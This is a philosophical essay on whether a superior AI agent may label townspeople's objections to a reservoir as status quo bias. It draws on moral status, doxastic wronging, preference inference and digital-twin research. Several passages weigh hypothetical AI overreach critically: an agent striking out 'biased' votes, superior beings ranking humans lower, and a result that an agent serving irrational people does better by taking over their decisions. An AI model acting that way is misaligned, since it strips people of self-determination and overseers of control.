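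McMahan doubts that belonging to the same species is a special relation that matters. It isn't close or personal like a parent's relation to a child, and he thinks it doesn't depend on shared values the way culture does. He sees it as more like belonging to the same race, a purely biological connection. Kumar, in *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, replies that there are more plausible ways than McMahan allows in which species could affect whether killing is permissible.

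Even if McMahan is wrong about this, his distinction limits what loyalty can do for us. He imagines Martians who come across human beings with very severe cognitive disabilities. Our fellowship with these people would give the Martians no reason of their own to treat them well, except perhaps indirectly, as we treat a dog better because it is somebody's pet. Similarly, the resisters' loyalty could give them a reason to stand together, but it wouldn't give the aliens a reason to leave them alone. The aliens could also be loyal to their own species, and the resisters could hardly object to that.

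McMahan also thinks that loyalty to our species does more harm than good. It may help some vulnerable humans, but it encourages us to ignore the interests of far more animals. In *The ethics of killing*, he compares it to nationalism, saying that solidarity within a nation can dull people's concern for outsiders. Williams remarks that critically minded people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate animals, but they would be subordinate to the managerial aliens. McMahan's complaint about animals might therefore be correct and still be only a weak objection to the resisters.

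Savulescu himself helped to work out a milder form of the view in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu 2016), which compares two fires. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human being or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person. They think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human is a person too, and they find it plausible that you may choose the human. They suggest you may do so because humans share, only with each other, the biological and cultural history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons.

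They regard this reason as very weak, and McMahan allows at most that we might do "marginally more" for other humans. Suppose a rescuer gives each human 10% more weight than each extraterrestrial. She will save ten humans over ten extraterrestrials, but twelve extraterrestrials over ten humans. If loyalty can only break ties, as Pugh and colleagues suggest, she will save eleven extraterrestrials over ten humans. In *Special Relations, Special Obligations, and Speciesism*, Qi also takes a middle position, on which we have special obligations to other humans but shouldn't always count their interests for more than comparable interests of animals.

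Partiality this weak couldn't justify the resisters if our prejudices were killing people. The resisters don't need it to oppose removal, because the aliens would be killing persons, which is seriously objectionable whatever the victims' species. Partiality is most useful against changes that would make us only somewhat better. Pugh and colleagues discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. A family may keep an old dining table because of the conversations they have had around it, though a new one would be sturdier. Cohen took the same attitude to human beings. He wouldn't want to eliminate all our bad features, such as envy, partly because they belong to the creatures we cherish.

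Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason. Pugh and colleagues also wonder whether his conservatism is only a bias towards the status quo, which is how the agent described the 300 objections to the reservoir. If Cohen is right, some of those voters may value the valley much as the family values its table. They might still vote for the reservoir if the drought were bad enough, but they wouldn't have to agree that they had been biased, and they could reasonably be sorry to have lost the valley.

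## The case against being classified, even accurately

A voter who feels no particular loyalty to humanity may still dislike having an agent sort her reactions, even if it sorts them correctly. So far the agent has only put 300 objections into a category. A superior intelligence could go much further and conclude that human beings count for less than it does. If it judges nearly everything better than we do, epistemic deference seems to require us to believe this too.

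### Whether a better mind would outrank us

Many people think we may harm an animal if others benefit enough, but may not use a person in that way. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether there could be a similar moral line between humans and beings above us. Those beings might then be permitted to sacrifice humans, even though it would be wrong for humans to sacrifice one another.

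Nozick imagined visitors from another planet who, as children, pass through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in us, and who say they then go through fourteen more. They can't explain the reasoning of these later stages to us, but they say it shows that they may sacrifice us for their own good. Nozick pointed out that a later stage may be a decline. Senility is a decline, even though people have to go through the rest of life to reach it.

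Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, gives an argument for believing such beings, provided they are sincere. He is thinking of humans whose minds technology has improved so much that they become "post-persons", with a higher moral status than persons have. His argument has four steps:

1. *Personhood may be a weak threshold.* Some people reason better than others, but we don't think this gives them a higher moral status. The philosopher Allen Buchanan takes this to mean that no improvement in reasoning could raise a person's status. Agar thinks an improvement far beyond the human range might. A language school puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough still moves up.
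2. *We couldn't understand what the higher status requires.* If it requires a certain kind of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, and would already have the status. So our failure to describe a higher status doesn't show that there isn't one.
3. *We should defer to those who can understand it.* Agar finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He would treat the views of sincere, cognitively superior beings about moral status in the same way.
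4. *They would probably find that there is one.* Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. If there are three levels in the range of minds we know, and practical reasoning can improve without limit, there is probably a fourth level somewhere above us.

Agar compares the last step with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which has to generalise from one inhabited planet, whereas he has three levels. But his three levels are weaker evidence than three inhabited planets would be, because humans drew up the list and put themselves at the top. The levels also differ in kind, since a sheep can feel, unlike a rock, and a person can answer for what she does, unlike a sheep. A much larger amount of what persons already have wouldn't necessarily produce another level.

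Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserved, and he thinks this would still be bad for us. We already sacrifice things of lower moral status for those of higher status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or carry out lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Agar thinks people are probably safe from such treatment only because nothing around them has a higher status, so they would lose that protection once post-persons existed. If people are safe because they can reason, they would stay safe, but he thinks this is less likely. People could not complain about the post-persons, who would be doing nothing wrong, but they could complain about whoever had created the post-persons. He concludes that we shouldn't risk creating them.

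The philosopher David Wasserman doubts that superior beings would be likely to reach the verdict that we are inferior in good faith, or that we would have good reason to accept it if they did. He thinks it extreme, even for a moral realist, to expect experts to establish moral truths as they do mathematical ones. Michael Smith, whose theory of moral truth Agar uses, pointed only to the gradual agreement people have reached on questions such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. In each case, people came to agree by giving up a ranking of people, which is some evidence that better moral reasoners would rank us less. Deferring to experts is also easier to justify in mathematics. A student who doubts that 0.999… equals 1 can learn the proof, but on Agar's view we could never follow the proof that we are inferior, and those who announced it would benefit if we believed them.

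Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but not that creating them would be wrong. Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us, whereas humans often mistreat monkeys. So although monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, the right comparison is with a world in which humans treated monkeys only as morality allows. If morality required humans to compensate monkeys for any harm, the monkeys in that world might be no worse off than if humans had never existed. Even if post-persons did make us worse off, the value of their own lives might outweigh our loss. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world of only animals. Adding them would harm the animals, but it isn't obvious that the observer should refuse.

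In a longer paper, *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) adds that ordinary people could lose protection without the overall distribution of protection getting worse. If 400 of the town's 1,000 voters became post-persons, for example, they might gain protection while the other 600 lost some. This may justify the change overall, but the 600 could still reasonably ask why they should bear that loss.

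The ranking also depends on the theory that reasoning gives a being its moral status. David DeGrazia tentatively defends a different theory, described in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012). On this theory, all sentient beings have the same moral status, and we owe some of them more only because they have more interests or stronger ones. An agent that felt nothing would get no status from its intelligence. Gray (2020) even argues, in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, that enhanced beings would rank below us. He bases moral status on vulnerability, and expects enhanced beings to be less vulnerable because they could control their own mental states.

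### Explaining an objection instead of answering it

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes we can take to other people. When we take the participant attitude, we can resent them, feel grateful to them and argue with them. When we take the objective attitude, we see them as things to be "managed or handled or cured or trained" (quoted in Marušić and White, 2018, *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*). Strawson thought that if our attitude to someone is wholly objective, we can fight or negotiate with them, but only pretend to reason with them.

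Marušić and White extend the contrast to belief with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley* that the philosopher Miranda Fricker made famous. Marge, who suspects Ripley, finds her missing fiancé's ring in his room and shows it to the fiancé's father. "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts," he replies. He attributes her suspicion to female intuition, so he doesn't examine it. Fricker thinks the injustice is the prejudice that makes him give Marge too little credit. Marušić and White think this account is incomplete, because people who reason together also owe each other answers.

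The father's explanation of Marge's suspicion is wrong, but a correct one would have been no better as a reply. Even if she had first suspected Ripley only because she disliked him, the ring would still have been in his room. Similarly, the agent may be right that a voter objects to the reservoir because she is attached to the valley. But if she has also said that the dam might cause a landslide, the agent still has to tell her whether it would.

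The intelligence can explain what caused the voter's objection and still answer it. A teacher may know that a pupil dropped a minus sign because he was tired, and still show him where he dropped it. It is unclear whether an artificial agent can take part in the relationships Strawson had in mind. If it can't, its diagnosis may be no more insulting than a thermometer reading, but the town council could still insult the voter by reading out the diagnosis instead of replying to her.

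### Whether a true belief can wrong someone

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that people can wrong one another by what they believe, apart from anything they do. In one of their examples, you have struggled with alcohol for years but have been sober for eight months. At a reception you resist having a drink, but another guest spills wine on your sleeve. When you get home, your spouse smells it, and you can see that she thinks you have been drinking. You understand why she thinks so, but it still hurts. If she apologised for not asking first, or for letting her suspicion show, but still believed you had been drinking, you would not be satisfied. Basu and Schroeder conclude that the belief itself wrongs you.

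This raises a puzzle, because a good enough justification usually means nobody has been wronged. Someone who misses lunch with you because he is rushing to his dying father may apologise out of politeness, but he doesn't owe you an apology. Strong evidence seems to justify a belief in the same way. Basu and Schroeder reply that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. A belief that would wrong someone if it were mistaken needs more than usual, so the smell of wine isn't enough.

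If they are right, the voter can object to a guess, even a correct one, but it is hard to see what she can object to once the agent has enough evidence to meet the higher standard. A complaint based on relationships might still apply. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, holds that our relationships consist partly of what we believe about one another. A husband who kept an accurate list of his wife's weaknesses might be a worse husband for it. But the agent isn't the voter's spouse, and she may not expect it to think well of her.

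Some philosophers deny that a belief can in itself wrong someone. *There is no such thing as doxastic wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief") argues that beliefs wrong people only because of something else, such as how the believer gathered the evidence. On this view, if the agent read the voter's private letters to find out why she voted no, it would owe her an apology for reading them but not for what it concluded.

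*Belief, blame, and inquiry* takes the other side, arguing that a belief can wrong the person it is about in two ways. It can close a question too soon, when only becoming more confident would have kept the question open, and it can amount to blame that she doesn't deserve. The agent could avoid the first wrong by saying that attachment is 90% likely to explain her vote, and then listening to her reply. To avoid the second, it could start by not calling her attachment "mere".

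### People like you

The agent could classify most objectors correctly without knowing much about any of them. Suppose it has found that 90% of objectors who have always lived beside the valley object only out of attachment to it. If it applies that label to 300 such people, it will be wrong about roughly 30. Its forecast of a majority could still be right, but each of the 30 could complain that it hadn't treated her as an individual.

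In "Treating People as Individuals" (2013), the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating someone as an individual means respecting her as a person who shapes her own life. Anyone judging her should give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how she has shaped it, and should not disparage her ability to make her own choices. Eidelson does not object to generalising about people in itself, since we can hardly judge anyone without doing it.

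On this view, the agent might fail to treat a voter as an individual even if it labelled her correctly. If she had sent the council twelve pages on the geology of the valley and the agent looked only at her address, it would have ignored the best evidence of how she made up her mind. But an agent that read every objector's submission in full would meet this demand much better than a busy official could. It might still disparage her ability to choose if it acted as though she could reach only one conclusion and didn't need to think it through.

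### Being known completely

The more the agent relies on facts about each person, the more it has to learn about her. In "Should We Want God to Exist?" (2011), Guy Kahane asked whether someone could reasonably hope that there is no God. If God exists, he knows everything we think and feel, and we are never fully independent. Kahane thought this could make the world worse in some respects, though it might be better in others. He thought it might make sense for someone whose life is built around privacy and independence to prefer a world without God.

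The complaint against being classified gets stronger as the classification gets more accurate. Someone who guesses wrongly at your motives hasn't learned anything private about you. An agent that can correctly pick out the 300 voters knows how each of them voted and why, so their ballots are no longer secret, even if the agent never tells anyone.

People give up privacy when they get something for it, as patients do with doctors, but patients can usually decide what to mention. God knows everything, but the town can limit what information the agent gets, if it can enforce the limit. An agent that knew only what people chose to tell it would make more mistakes about them, but some voters would prefer that to giving up more privacy.

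### Labels that change people

An accurate label may also stop being accurate once people hear it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. People, unlike quarks, can find out how others classify them and change in response. One of his examples was multiple personality. When American psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often in the 1970s, their patients typically had two or three personalities. Within about ten years the average was 17, and psychiatrists had changed their account of the disorder to match.

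If the agent dismisses attachment to the valley, people who love it may learn to talk about newts instead. Others may accept the label proudly and found a preservation society. A superior agent might foresee these reactions, but publishing its forecast could change how people vote. Suppose 680 people would vote yes if nobody published a forecast, and that for every four votes by which a published forecast exceeds 500, one supporter votes no out of resentment. If the agent publishes 680, only 635 people will vote yes. If it publishes 644, exactly 644 will, so the forecast will be right, but publishing it will have changed 36 votes.

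Some experiments suggest that people adapt to an artificial judge. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In the basic design, they told some people that an AI would assess them and others that a human would, then compared how the two groups presented themselves.

| Setting | Participants | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor |
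|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach to tasks (1 to 7) | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| The same application | 513 | Intuitive approach to tasks (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.82 |
| First stage of a two-stage study | 1,138 | Analytical approach to tasks (1 to 7) | 5.85 | 5.60 |
| Application to join a real research pool | 1,789 | Median total rank of four analytical traits (10 is most analytical, 26 least) | 16 | 18 |

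In the two-stage study, people who described themselves without any assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. Compared with that baseline, people adjusted their self-descriptions for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would get in under AI assessment but not under human assessment. They chose the cutoff of 6 as an illustration, so the 27% is not an estimate of how many real hiring decisions would change.

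Participants seem to do this because they believe AI favors analysis over intuition. When they first wrote about why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they no longer presented themselves as more analytical than people with a human assessor, but as slightly less so. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the original effect but did not remove it.

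These effects are mostly small, and nearly all the participants came from an online panel. A pilot study with 278 freelancers applying for a real job found effects in the same direction, but the researchers couldn't guarantee that they had assigned people at random. The studies also support only the first half of Hacking's loop. They show people changing how they describe themselves, but not assessors changing their categories in response.

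Goergen and colleagues repeated the basic finding in four smaller studies, but no other team seems to have published a direct replication. The nearest later evidence is *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), for which Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures. Those who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions than those who expected a graduate student (251 characters on average, against 229) but spent less time on each one. Their captions were also worse for a given length, and they were about twice as likely to use outside tools, judging by how often they pasted in text. These changes differ from the one Goergen and colleagues found, and both effects may shift as people's ideas about AI change. But even an assessor that reads people's writing better than any human could be misled, because people wrote it for the assessor they imagined.

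### The case for an accurate judge

Humans classify one another all the time, often badly. If the town sends the agent away, the mayor may go on calling all 620 objectors sentimental, when the agent called only 300 of them that and cleared the other 320. An accurate judge would have known how the wine got on your sleeve, and would have listened to Marge. Many complaints about labels are really about prejudice or carelessness, and a better judge might be the best remedy.

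A better judge could also be more consistent. A council official may listen carefully to the first objector and lose patience by the thirtieth, but an agent could give the same attention to all 620. It could also cost less. Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 and about a day's programming to have an AI grade every caption in their experiment, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours and cost $6,480. At those prices, the town could afford to give every objector a full hearing.

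Evidence from hiring suggests that AI can help. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a trial by Jabarian and Henkel that compared human and AI interviewers across 53,660 job applications. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and higher short-term retention. Human recruiters still evaluated the applicants and decided whom to hire, so the trial supports using AI to conduct interviews more than to evaluate applicants. *Better Together* (2025) cites earlier research in which screening raised interview rates for nontraditional candidates, and a 2008 study by Autor and Scarborough that found no evidence that standardised assessments harm minority applicants.

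Respectful treatment doesn't require a human either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* discusses a theory of fair procedure on which applicants care whether a procedure is relevant to the job, consistent and respectful, whether it lets them show what they can do, and whether anyone explains it to them. An AI could do well on all of these. In two studies, applicants thought better of an organisation when a human manager reviewed an AI's rejection, but this didn't show that the reviewed decisions were fairer or more accurate. Someone who insists on a human judge may be choosing a less fair result because being judged by a human feels better.

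This is a good reason to prefer the agent when somebody has to classify people anyway. An employer with one job and fifty applicants has to choose between them, and should want to do it accurately. But the town didn't have to sort its voters by motive. It already counted a vote cast out of habit the same as a vote cast after a month of research. If it turns the agent away, it can keep counting votes that way, without asking the mayor to judge people's motives instead.

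### The voter and the word "bias"

Suppose the agent tells a voter that her objection is mere bias towards the status quo. Setting aside whether anyone could verify this, suppose it is true and she has good reason to believe it. She should then re-examine her other arguments, because people often collect arguments for what they already want. If she has warned of landslides, she should be more willing to believe that the slope is safe. But the agent should show her the survey of the slope, and then it hardly needs to mention her bias. If the survey shows that the slope is unsafe, the whole town needs to know, even if bias led her to raise the warning.

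She may have no such argument and just love the valley as it is. The agent would still have to justify the word "mere", and being right about her psychology doesn't do that. She could also ask how it learned this about her, and ask it not to name her at the next town meeting.

Her complaint would be much more serious if the agent struck out her vote. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* notes that we usually think adults may exclude children from voting, and may set up political institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings far more capable than us might claim a similar right to set up arrangements that left us out. An agent that cancelled 300 votes because they were biased would be doing this on a small scale, and would have gone from classifying objections to ranking the people who made them. To be consistent, it would also have to cancel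 the votes of supporters swayed by the contractor's brochure, and the town would soon be counting only the votes the agent approved of.

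## Can an outside agent know what people want better than they do?

Whether or not labelling 300 voters wrongs them, the agent needs a way to label them correctly. It saw how they voted, and may have watched them for years before that. A woman who has watched her husband for years may know that he will hate the cruise he has just booked. But it is surprisingly hard to explain how she could have learned this from his behaviour, and a superior intelligence would have the same difficulty.

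### One vote and four explanations

Take one voter, Ruth, who voted no. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, would describe her in three parts. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, R, is how much she wants each outcome. Her planner, p, turns what she wants into what she does, and includes all her biases and lapses. The three fit together like this:

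p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and has to work out p and R from it. Ruth's vote allows at least four answers:

| What Ruth wants | How she decides | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
| The valley as it is | She picks what she wants most | No |
| The reservoir | She turns down any big change to the place where she lives | No |
| Nothing in particular | She votes no whatever she wants | No |
| The reservoir | She always picks what she wants least | No |

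The first row describes a rational opponent, and the second is roughly the agent's diagnosis. The last two are absurd, but they fit the vote just as well.

Watching Ruth for longer would not settle what she wants. If she has also turned down a new job and a new kitchen, she may resist change, or she may have disliked both. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every possible situation, any reward function would still be possible. Their one-line proof is that, whatever wants you attribute to Ruth, you can define a planner that ignores them and does what she does.

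This could harm Ruth. For any policy the agent follows on her behalf, there is some set of wants that fits everything she has ever done and under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. The third row has a very short program, which needs only a record of what Ruth does and a note that she wants nothing. Another short program says that Ruth wants exactly whatever she does, which would mean she has never made a mistake. A believable explanation has to include much more, such as how strongly she clings to the status quo, and why she does so more over valleys than over kitchens. It is therefore probably longer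 than the implausible ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture.

They have a firmer result about opposites. To turn the first row into the fourth, you put one minus sign in front of Ruth's wants and another in front of her planner. The two signs cancel out, so she behaves the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program in any reasonable programming language. An observer who favors the simplest explanation therefore has no reason to conclude that Ruth loves the valley rather than that she wants it under water and is hopeless at getting what she wants.

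An agent that could see inside Ruth's head might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, think from his confident manner that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. If we could read the procedure she followed, we could see whether it used her cards or his manner. But we would need to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented his manner, and those parts aren't labelled.

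### Who supplies the missing assumptions

People can tell bias from preference, and they often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that we did not get from observation. They see this as a case of Hume's point that you can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Several such assumptions would decide Ruth's case. One is that what a person says calmly, after hearing both sides, is good evidence of what she wants. If Ruth still says after a month of meetings that she wants the valley dry, she belongs in the first row. Another is that a person's motive doesn't count if she would be embarrassed to discover it. If Ruth would be embarrassed to learn that she votes against every change, she may belong in the second row.

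The agent could learn these assumptions from us and might apply them more consistently than we do, but people disagree about some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. The agent has to get its assumptions from Ruth, her neighbours or the engineers who built it, and it can't work out which source to use just by being more intelligent. The number of voters it judges to be biased might depend on the source.

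The result applies to anyone who judges what Ruth wants by her behaviour, including her friends. Ruth can also draw on her own thoughts and feelings, but people can be wrong about those too, so none of this makes her the better judge.

Deciding that a person is irrational also carries a danger. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent trying to satisfy an irrational person's wants will generally do better, by its own measure, if it takes over that person's decisions. They add that their mathematics has no term for self-determination, so someone would have to put one in.

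### Would they drain it?

The agent's label for the 300, status quo bias, is more specific than "irrational", so it may be easier to test. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. By this definition, the agent has to show both that Ruth likes things as they are and that she is mistaken to.

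Two studies that Bostrom and Ord cite illustrate the difference. In one, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90% kept what they had. This looks like bias, but the students may have grown fond of what they were given, and that isn't a mistake. Fondness is less likely to explain the results of the other study, a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Of those with the more reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

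The reversal test is a way of finding such cases. If someone thinks increasing some quantity, such as average human intelligence, would be bad, we ask whether reducing it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present level happens to be the best one, since most levels aren't. If she can't, we have some reason to suspect bias.

Nobody can make a dry valley drier, so the closest available test is to ask whether the same voters would drain the reservoir if the town had built it fifty years ago. If Ruth would drain it to get the valley back, she isn't just favouring whatever is already there, but if she would keep it, the agent's diagnosis looks more plausible.

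But she could reasonably refuse both to build the reservoir and to drain it, because both would cost a lot. Suppose that, in some common unit, the valley is worth 100 to her and the reservoir 110, and that building would cost 30 and draining 20. Building would leave her with 110 − 30 = 80 instead of 100, and draining would leave her with 100 − 20 = 80 instead of 110. She is right to refuse each time, even though she thinks the reservoir is slightly better. If building cost only 5, she would need another reason to refuse. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of defence. Their example is the United States, which keeps its old units of measurement although few people doubt that the metric system is better.

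Attachment can have the same effect. Ruth learned to ride a bicycle in the valley, but if it had been flooded, she would have learned to sail on the reservoir instead. It isn't inconsistent to love whichever place you grew up in. Bostrom and Ord reply that a voter judging what would be best for everyone can't just go by her own preferences. She should count other people's attachments among the consequences, and she may misjudge them. People tend to overestimate how long they will feel bad about a change, so if Ruth says the town would never get over losing the valley, the agent could fairly ask how other towns recovered from losing theirs.

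Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, which is meant to account for transition costs. If the town's springs were drying up, would the town build a reservoir to maintain its present water supply? If so, and the springs later recovered, would it drain the reservoir to get rid of the extra water? If not, the extra water seems worth having, and there is a strong case for building the reservoir now.

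This works well for Bostrom and Ord's example, a safe and cheap treatment that raises intelligence. It works badly for the reservoir, because the valley is gone by the time the springs recover, so it could be sensible for the town to keep the reservoir even if it should never have built it. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the original test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

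The agent could still learn something by asking a random half of the town about the real valley and the other half about an identical valley that is already under water. Suppose 62% would keep the valley dry, but only 32% would drain it. Then for at least 30% of people, the answer depends on the starting point. In a town of 1,000, that is at least 300 voters, which matches the agent's own figure. But the experiment wouldn't identify them or show that they lacked good reasons for letting the starting point matter.

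### Predicting what people will say

A superior intelligence might predict what Ruth would say without explaining her votes. Researchers now test how well language models can do this by giving a model a large amount of information about a real person, asking it to answer new questions as that person would, and comparing its answers with the person's own. They often call the simulated person a digital twin.

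In the best-known of these projects, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early results the simulations scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. That score is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency when they answered again two weeks later. It is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the same scale, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports 74% for simulations given only facts such as age, sex and race, and 83% for simulations that used only the interview.

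Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added survey answers to the interviews. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered over 500 questions, and compared their responses with those of their digital twins. The two projects score accuracy differently, so figures in this table can be compared only within a row.

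| Test | Random answers | Nothing known about the person | Demographics only | Full information | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, survey answers matched | 35% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park and colleagues, average error in games played for money (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Peng and colleagues, closeness of answers (1 is perfect) | 0.629 | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 | not reported |
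| Peng and colleagues, correlation with the person's answers | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.197 | not reported |

An agent that predicted "no" for every voter in the town would be right 62% of the time without knowing anything about them. In Park's survey, the "nothing known" baseline is to predict the most common answer for everyone, which is right 59.3% of the time. The full simulations do much better, closing about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the consistency of people's own answers.

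The twins in Peng's studies did little better with 500 answers than with a handful of demographic facts. Their correlation with real people was higher with the 500 answers, but still low at 0.197. This correlation measures whether the people who agree most strongly with a statement also have the twins whose answers show the strongest agreement. A twin based only on common preferences, such as liking clean water and disliking taxes, would seem accurate over a whole questionnaire, but its answers wouldn't show how Ruth differs from her neighbours.

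Park's simulations may have done better because they used a newer model and because the interviews often covered related subjects. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. If someone mentions studying full-time, for example, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. Peng's participants, by contrast, faced many new situations, such as deciding whether to share a particular article.

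Richer information also didn't help predict what people did in the games, where they divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger. The simulations chose too much like a calculating player. So even if a simulation predicts Ruth's survey answers well, it may not predict what she will do when she has to pay for water.

In other recent tests, too, models predicted groups better than individuals. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used past answers to simulate members of a Dutch survey panel. The simulations improved the match to the panel's overall spread of answers, especially on stable values, but had limited success with particular people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire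 as each person. The models did best with people near the average. They often gave middling answers for people with very high or very low scores, so similar models might be most wrong about the voters who love the valley most.

The twins do transfer to some new questions. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* reports success with 30 new people and 20 new products, though only within one pricing task. A system described in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) sensibly answers for a person only when it is more than 75% confident and otherwise asks her, which it did for 48.9% of questions.

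A superior intelligence would presumably beat all these scores. It might even beat people's own consistency, if some of the changes in their answers are noise. But in every one of these tests, the correct answer is whatever the person said or did, so a perfect score would show that the agent knew what Ruth would say but couldn't show that she was wrong.

### Faces, and patients who can't answer

The agent might watch people's faces at the town meeting to learn what they feel but don't say. "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. Angry people scowled only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

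Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people at the meeting are angry, and that 30% of the angry people and 10% of everyone else scowl. Then 60 angry people and 80 others are scowling, so a machine that labels everyone who scowls as angry will be wrong about more than half of the people it labels. It will also miss the 140 angry people who aren't scowling.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to study six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tend to occur in similar situations around the world. For instance, people make similar faces at fireworks. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't establish what any one person feels, because it connects faces with situations. In a meta-analysis the same year, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that people who feel an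 emotion usually don't produce the full expression that textbooks pair with it.

An agent that also used voices, posture and heart rates might do much better than one that used faces alone. But researchers usually find out what someone feels by asking her, so they again score the agent against her own report. And even if the agent detected that Ruth was angry, it would still have to work out what she was angry about, which could be the reservoir or the agent itself.

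Doctors sometimes have to predict what patients want because the patients can't tell them. They usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies that had asked people what treatment they would want for imaginary illnesses and asked their relatives to guess the answers. The relatives were right 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people want. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing instead.

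Critics of the first proposal say that even if most men of 80 would refuse a ventilator, that isn't this man's reason for refusing one. Defenders reply that he would probably care more about getting the treatment he wanted than about how his doctors worked it out, and that a prediction could spare his family a painful guess. Earp's version partly answers the critics, because it would start from what the patient himself wrote.

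Both versions would still predict what he would have said when he was well and only imagining the illness. People who become ill sometimes change their minds and find a life bearable that they once thought they would refuse. The case for using a predictor is strongest when the patient can't speak and somebody has to decide. That argument doesn't extend to the town's voters, because they can speak.

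### Advisers who know everything

The agent claims to know what the 300 would want on reflection, though nobody has yet said what that is. Harsanyi's informed preferences and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition both rely on a better-informed version of you. Philosophers call this version an ideal adviser, and on one influential view, what is good for you is whatever this adviser would want for you.

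Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. He claims that you can judge some kinds of life only by living them, and that living one may leave you unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has farmed a valley for forty years can't experience what it is like never to have known it. The adviser would need to live one life, forget it, live the next, and then recover the memories of each to compare them. It isn't clear that those memories would still convey what each life had been like. Sobel also worried that such a superior adviser might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

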